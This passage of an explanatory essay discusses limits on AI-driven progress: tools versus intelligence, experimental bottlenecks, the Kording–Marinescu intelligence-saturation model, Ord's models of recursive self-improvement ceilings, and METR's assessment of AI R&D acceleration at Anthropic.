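Chollet agrees that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes in Noahpinion, he treats these as separate from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency at acquiring skills. He adds that tools already give people most of these advantages. Someone with a notebook and a search engine can look up more facts than anyone could memorise, and a calculator does arithmetic faster than Einstein could.

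How much a tool helps depends on how often the work has to go back to a person. If software does half of a job instantly and a person does the other half, the job gets done only twice as fast. No tool lets people copy themselves, either. Smith points out that the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, while anyone with the money can build another data centre and run more AI. He compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. A new mathematician takes about 25 years to raise and train, but a trained program can be running on more computers the same day.

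Smith also thinks machines could collect knowledge that is now scattered among many people. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, no single person at Zeiss knows how the company does it, because the skill consists of many small tricks and each employee knows different ones. An AI that received data from cameras, gloves and sensors all over a factory might learn such tricks and suggest improvements. This would require processing a lot of data quickly, but not better judgement than the employees have.

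Smith's most ambitious suggestion is that some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", are too complex and diffuse for any person to grasp or explain to someone else. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication, with little success, and then language models learned to communicate without anyone finding the rules. Smith thinks parts of economics or the behaviour of plasmas may be similar. Groups of people couldn't overcome this limit by working together, because someone would still have to grasp each pattern and put it into words.

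A toy example shows both the strength and the weakness of this idea. Suppose there are 2,501 independent clues to a yes-or-no question, and each points to the right answer only 52% of the time. Someone who goes by the majority of seven clues will be right 54% of the time. Counting 401 clues raises this to 79%, and counting all of them raises it to 98%. The pattern is too diffuse to notice at a glance, but a person with a spreadsheet can count clues as well as any AI, which is Chollet's point. The task gets harder if the meaning of each clue depends on the others, as the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, because even 401 clues form 80,200 pairs. A person could give the data to a program that learns the pattern, but then the program is doing the pattern recognition.

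Protein folding is a better example of a cloud law than language. Every child learns to speak without being able to state the rules, but scientists couldn't judge a protein's shape by eye, and AlphaFold learned to predict it. If there are many such cases, they count against the assumption that no machine recognises patterns much better than people. Smith says that his cloud laws require AI only to hold more data in mind than a person can, not to be more intelligent. But learning a regularity from data is still pattern recognition, however much memory it takes, so the human ceiling would apply only to patterns small enough for a human mind.

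### Waiting for the world

Pinker's other objection to the sped-up Einstein was that experiments would take as long as ever. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time, and a machine thinks s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s).

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes the project only twice as fast, and if it takes up 90%, about ten times as fast. Pinker is therefore right that science would speed up much less than the scientists. A week-long experiment would feel like 19 years to the sped-up Einstein.

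But scientists don't always use the data they already have. One of Aaronson's readers argued that special relativity needed only Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which physicists had by 1862. If so, a fast enough thinker could have discovered special relativity 43 years early and general relativity 53 years early. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws, so they could have checked general relativity against that orbit. They would still have had to wait for an eclipse to test whether the sun bends starlight.

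Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a list of such delays in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things would hold it back:

- Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed, so some experiments can't go faster.
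- Sometimes the necessary data don't exist, and thinking harder can't replace them.
- Some systems are chaotic or too complicated to predict much better than people already do.
- Laws, institutions and people's unwillingness to change their habits prevent or delay many projects.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, set limits that nobody can get around.

Amodei thought the geniuses would eventually get around some of these obstacles, for instance by inventing quicker experiments. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within a decade, which is five to ten times the normal pace. The formula above gives that speedup if thinking becomes instantaneous and unavoidable waiting makes up 10% to 20% of current research time. Nobody has measured the real share, and it probably varies widely between fields.

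Reed thinks a lack of practice would hold the geniuses back even more. AI companies have plenty of text about negotiating or running a company, but few records of people doing it step by step. He compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve the problem, because for most tasks there is nothing relevant to learn from. Reed argues that AI systems also couldn't simulate the missing data, because nobody knows what customers will choose until they choose it. He concludes that AI will become superhuman in most fields only by working in them, which takes time and requires customers willing to share their data.

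Copying would make this apprenticeship much shorter. If a thousand copies each spent a year at a different company, they would gather a thousand years of experience, and developers could use all of it to train the next version. People can't merge their experience like this. But copying wouldn't help when feedback is slow. A thousand copies that each make a 20-year investment still have to wait 20 years to find out whether they chose well.

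### When physical inputs run short

A machine could also be superintelligent and still change the economy less than people expect. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely clever. The player would still miss some balls, because there is a limit to how fast arms and legs can move.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, turned this idea into an economic model. They divide production into a physical part, P, which includes everything that requires being somewhere or handling something, and an intelligence part, I, which includes everything that people or machines could do remotely. Total output is

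Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where τ is the weight of the physical part. The key parameter is ρ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the two are complements, like a cook and a kitchen, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. With P fixed, output can then never exceed τ^(1/ρ) × P, no matter how large I becomes. If ρ is above zero, intelligence can substitute for physical inputs well enough for output to keep growing.

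In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, ρ is about −2/3 and τ is 0.2. The table shows how output changes if only intelligence increases, starting from an economy in which P, I and Y all equal 1. The other columns use other values of ρ that they tried.

| Intelligence, I | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2/3 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 33 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 163 | 487 |
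| 1 million | 5.0 | 11.2 | 9,300 | 423,000 |
| Upper limit | 5.0 | 11.2 | 9.8 million | None |

In the baseline, the first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples output, while going from a thousand times the starting level to a million times adds only about 6%. But the limit depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured for this purpose. Kording and Marinescu took their value from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing. They chose τ to illustrate a possible path for wages, and changing it would move the baseline limit to 32 (if τ were 0.1) or 5 (if it were 0.35). The limit would also be hard to find by watching the economy, because the four versions differ by less than a factor of two after a tenfold increase in intelligence, as the first row shows.

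One piece of evidence for saturation is that computers and communications technology added no more than about one percentage point to annual growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, when computing power was doubling about every two years. This fits saturation, but it would also fit if companies were slow to learn how to use computers.

The most serious objection, raised by one of Kording's readers, is that a lack of intelligence, rather than poor hardware, may be the main thing holding robots back. If so, better AI would soon increase the physical input too. The formula puts no limit on output when both inputs grow, since ten times as much of each gives ten times as much output. Kording and Marinescu reply that hardware gets cheaper slowly. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so the price took 30 years to fall to about a fifth.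 The price of using AI for a given task was halving every six months, a rate at which it falls to a fifth in 14 months.

They add that if robots took over much physical work, their model could simply divide the economy into work that machines can do and work that still needs people. That would preserve their analysis of wages, but the limit on output would then depend on how much work people still had to do. Past robot prices also don't show how fast prices would fall if robots built robots. Kording and Marinescu give a good reason to expect that until then the economy will grow more slowly than AI improves, but they don't give a reason to think that AI itself will stop improving.

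### Ceilings on self-improvement

AI systems already help to build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how fast this could go and what would stop it. He starts from a common equation,

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A measures an AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is growing, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than that, and if r is above 1, A reaches infinity after a finite time. With A starting at 1 and k equal to 1 per year, an r of 0.8 gives a capability of 32 after five years. An r of 1 gives 148, and an r of 1.2 gives infinity.

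A need not measure intelligence. Ord describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which every AI researcher is only as good as a human one, and A is the efficiency with which they run. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. In this model

r = 1 + λ − β,

where λ is lower the more the researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is higher the faster new ideas become hard to find. If λ is 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. So a ceiling on how well each researcher thinks wouldn't prevent an explosion in the amount of research, though Ord notes that it would be an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence.

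Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach infinity, so something has to slow the growth first. For exponential growth, Ord gives the standard correction:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

The second term is tiny at first, but it grows faster than the first and cancels it when A reaches K, the ceiling. The table shows A when k is 1 per year, with no ceiling and with two different ones.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
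|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 60 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 523 | 92 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 957 | 99.6 |

After a year, the three cases look the same. Even after three years, only very accurate measurements could distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from no ceiling.

There can also be a limit on how fast growth happens. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the job of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time for each round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, could shrink towards zero. If every doubling took at least a month, speed would never become infinite, but it could still increase 4,096-fold in a year. Ord finds it most plausible that growth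 would accelerate from a human pace to a machine pace, continue exponentially for a while, and then level off at a ceiling.

Several things could set that ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and couldn't foresee chaotic events. A machine confined to our solar system would have the energy of only one star. Before reaching either limit, AI might be held back by the limits of silicon chips, or of neural networks on any chip. It might also lack training data for some skills, or the process might stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started it.

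Only a limit on reasoning itself would apply to every possible machine. If AI stopped improving near the human level, people might think it had reached that limit when it had only reached the limit of its chips or training data. In that case, a different starting system might go further. Ord points out that discussions of self-improvement sometimes assume it would end only at perfect rationality, but it could stop well short of that, and at different levels in different cases.

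He also warns that a measure can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening, as on Hutter's 1/(1 − I) scale when I reaches 1. If A is the average number of tasks a system completes between failures, A becomes infinite once the system gets every task right. The system is then perfectly reliable at those tasks, but it might still be unable to do harder ones.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

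There is now some evidence about how much AI speeds up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main conclusion, quoted in TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many tests, the rate was 1.9 times what it had been before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

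CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. It thought AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. People were still in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant.

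The gain for the company was much smaller than the gains its employees reported. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. By the formula for experiments and thinking, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work would double the overall pace if the rest took as long as before. That may partly explain the gap, but METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls.

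METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

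If AI had already reached a ceiling on the tasks in the index, scores would have stopped rising, so these results count against such a ceiling. They can't show where a higher ceiling might be. As Ord argues, we can't tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will explode or level off unless we already know the shape of the curve. Doubling the pace also doesn't change the height of the ceiling. If k in Ord's equation were 2 instead of 1, A would reach 60 in two and a half years instead of five, but its ceiling would still be 100.
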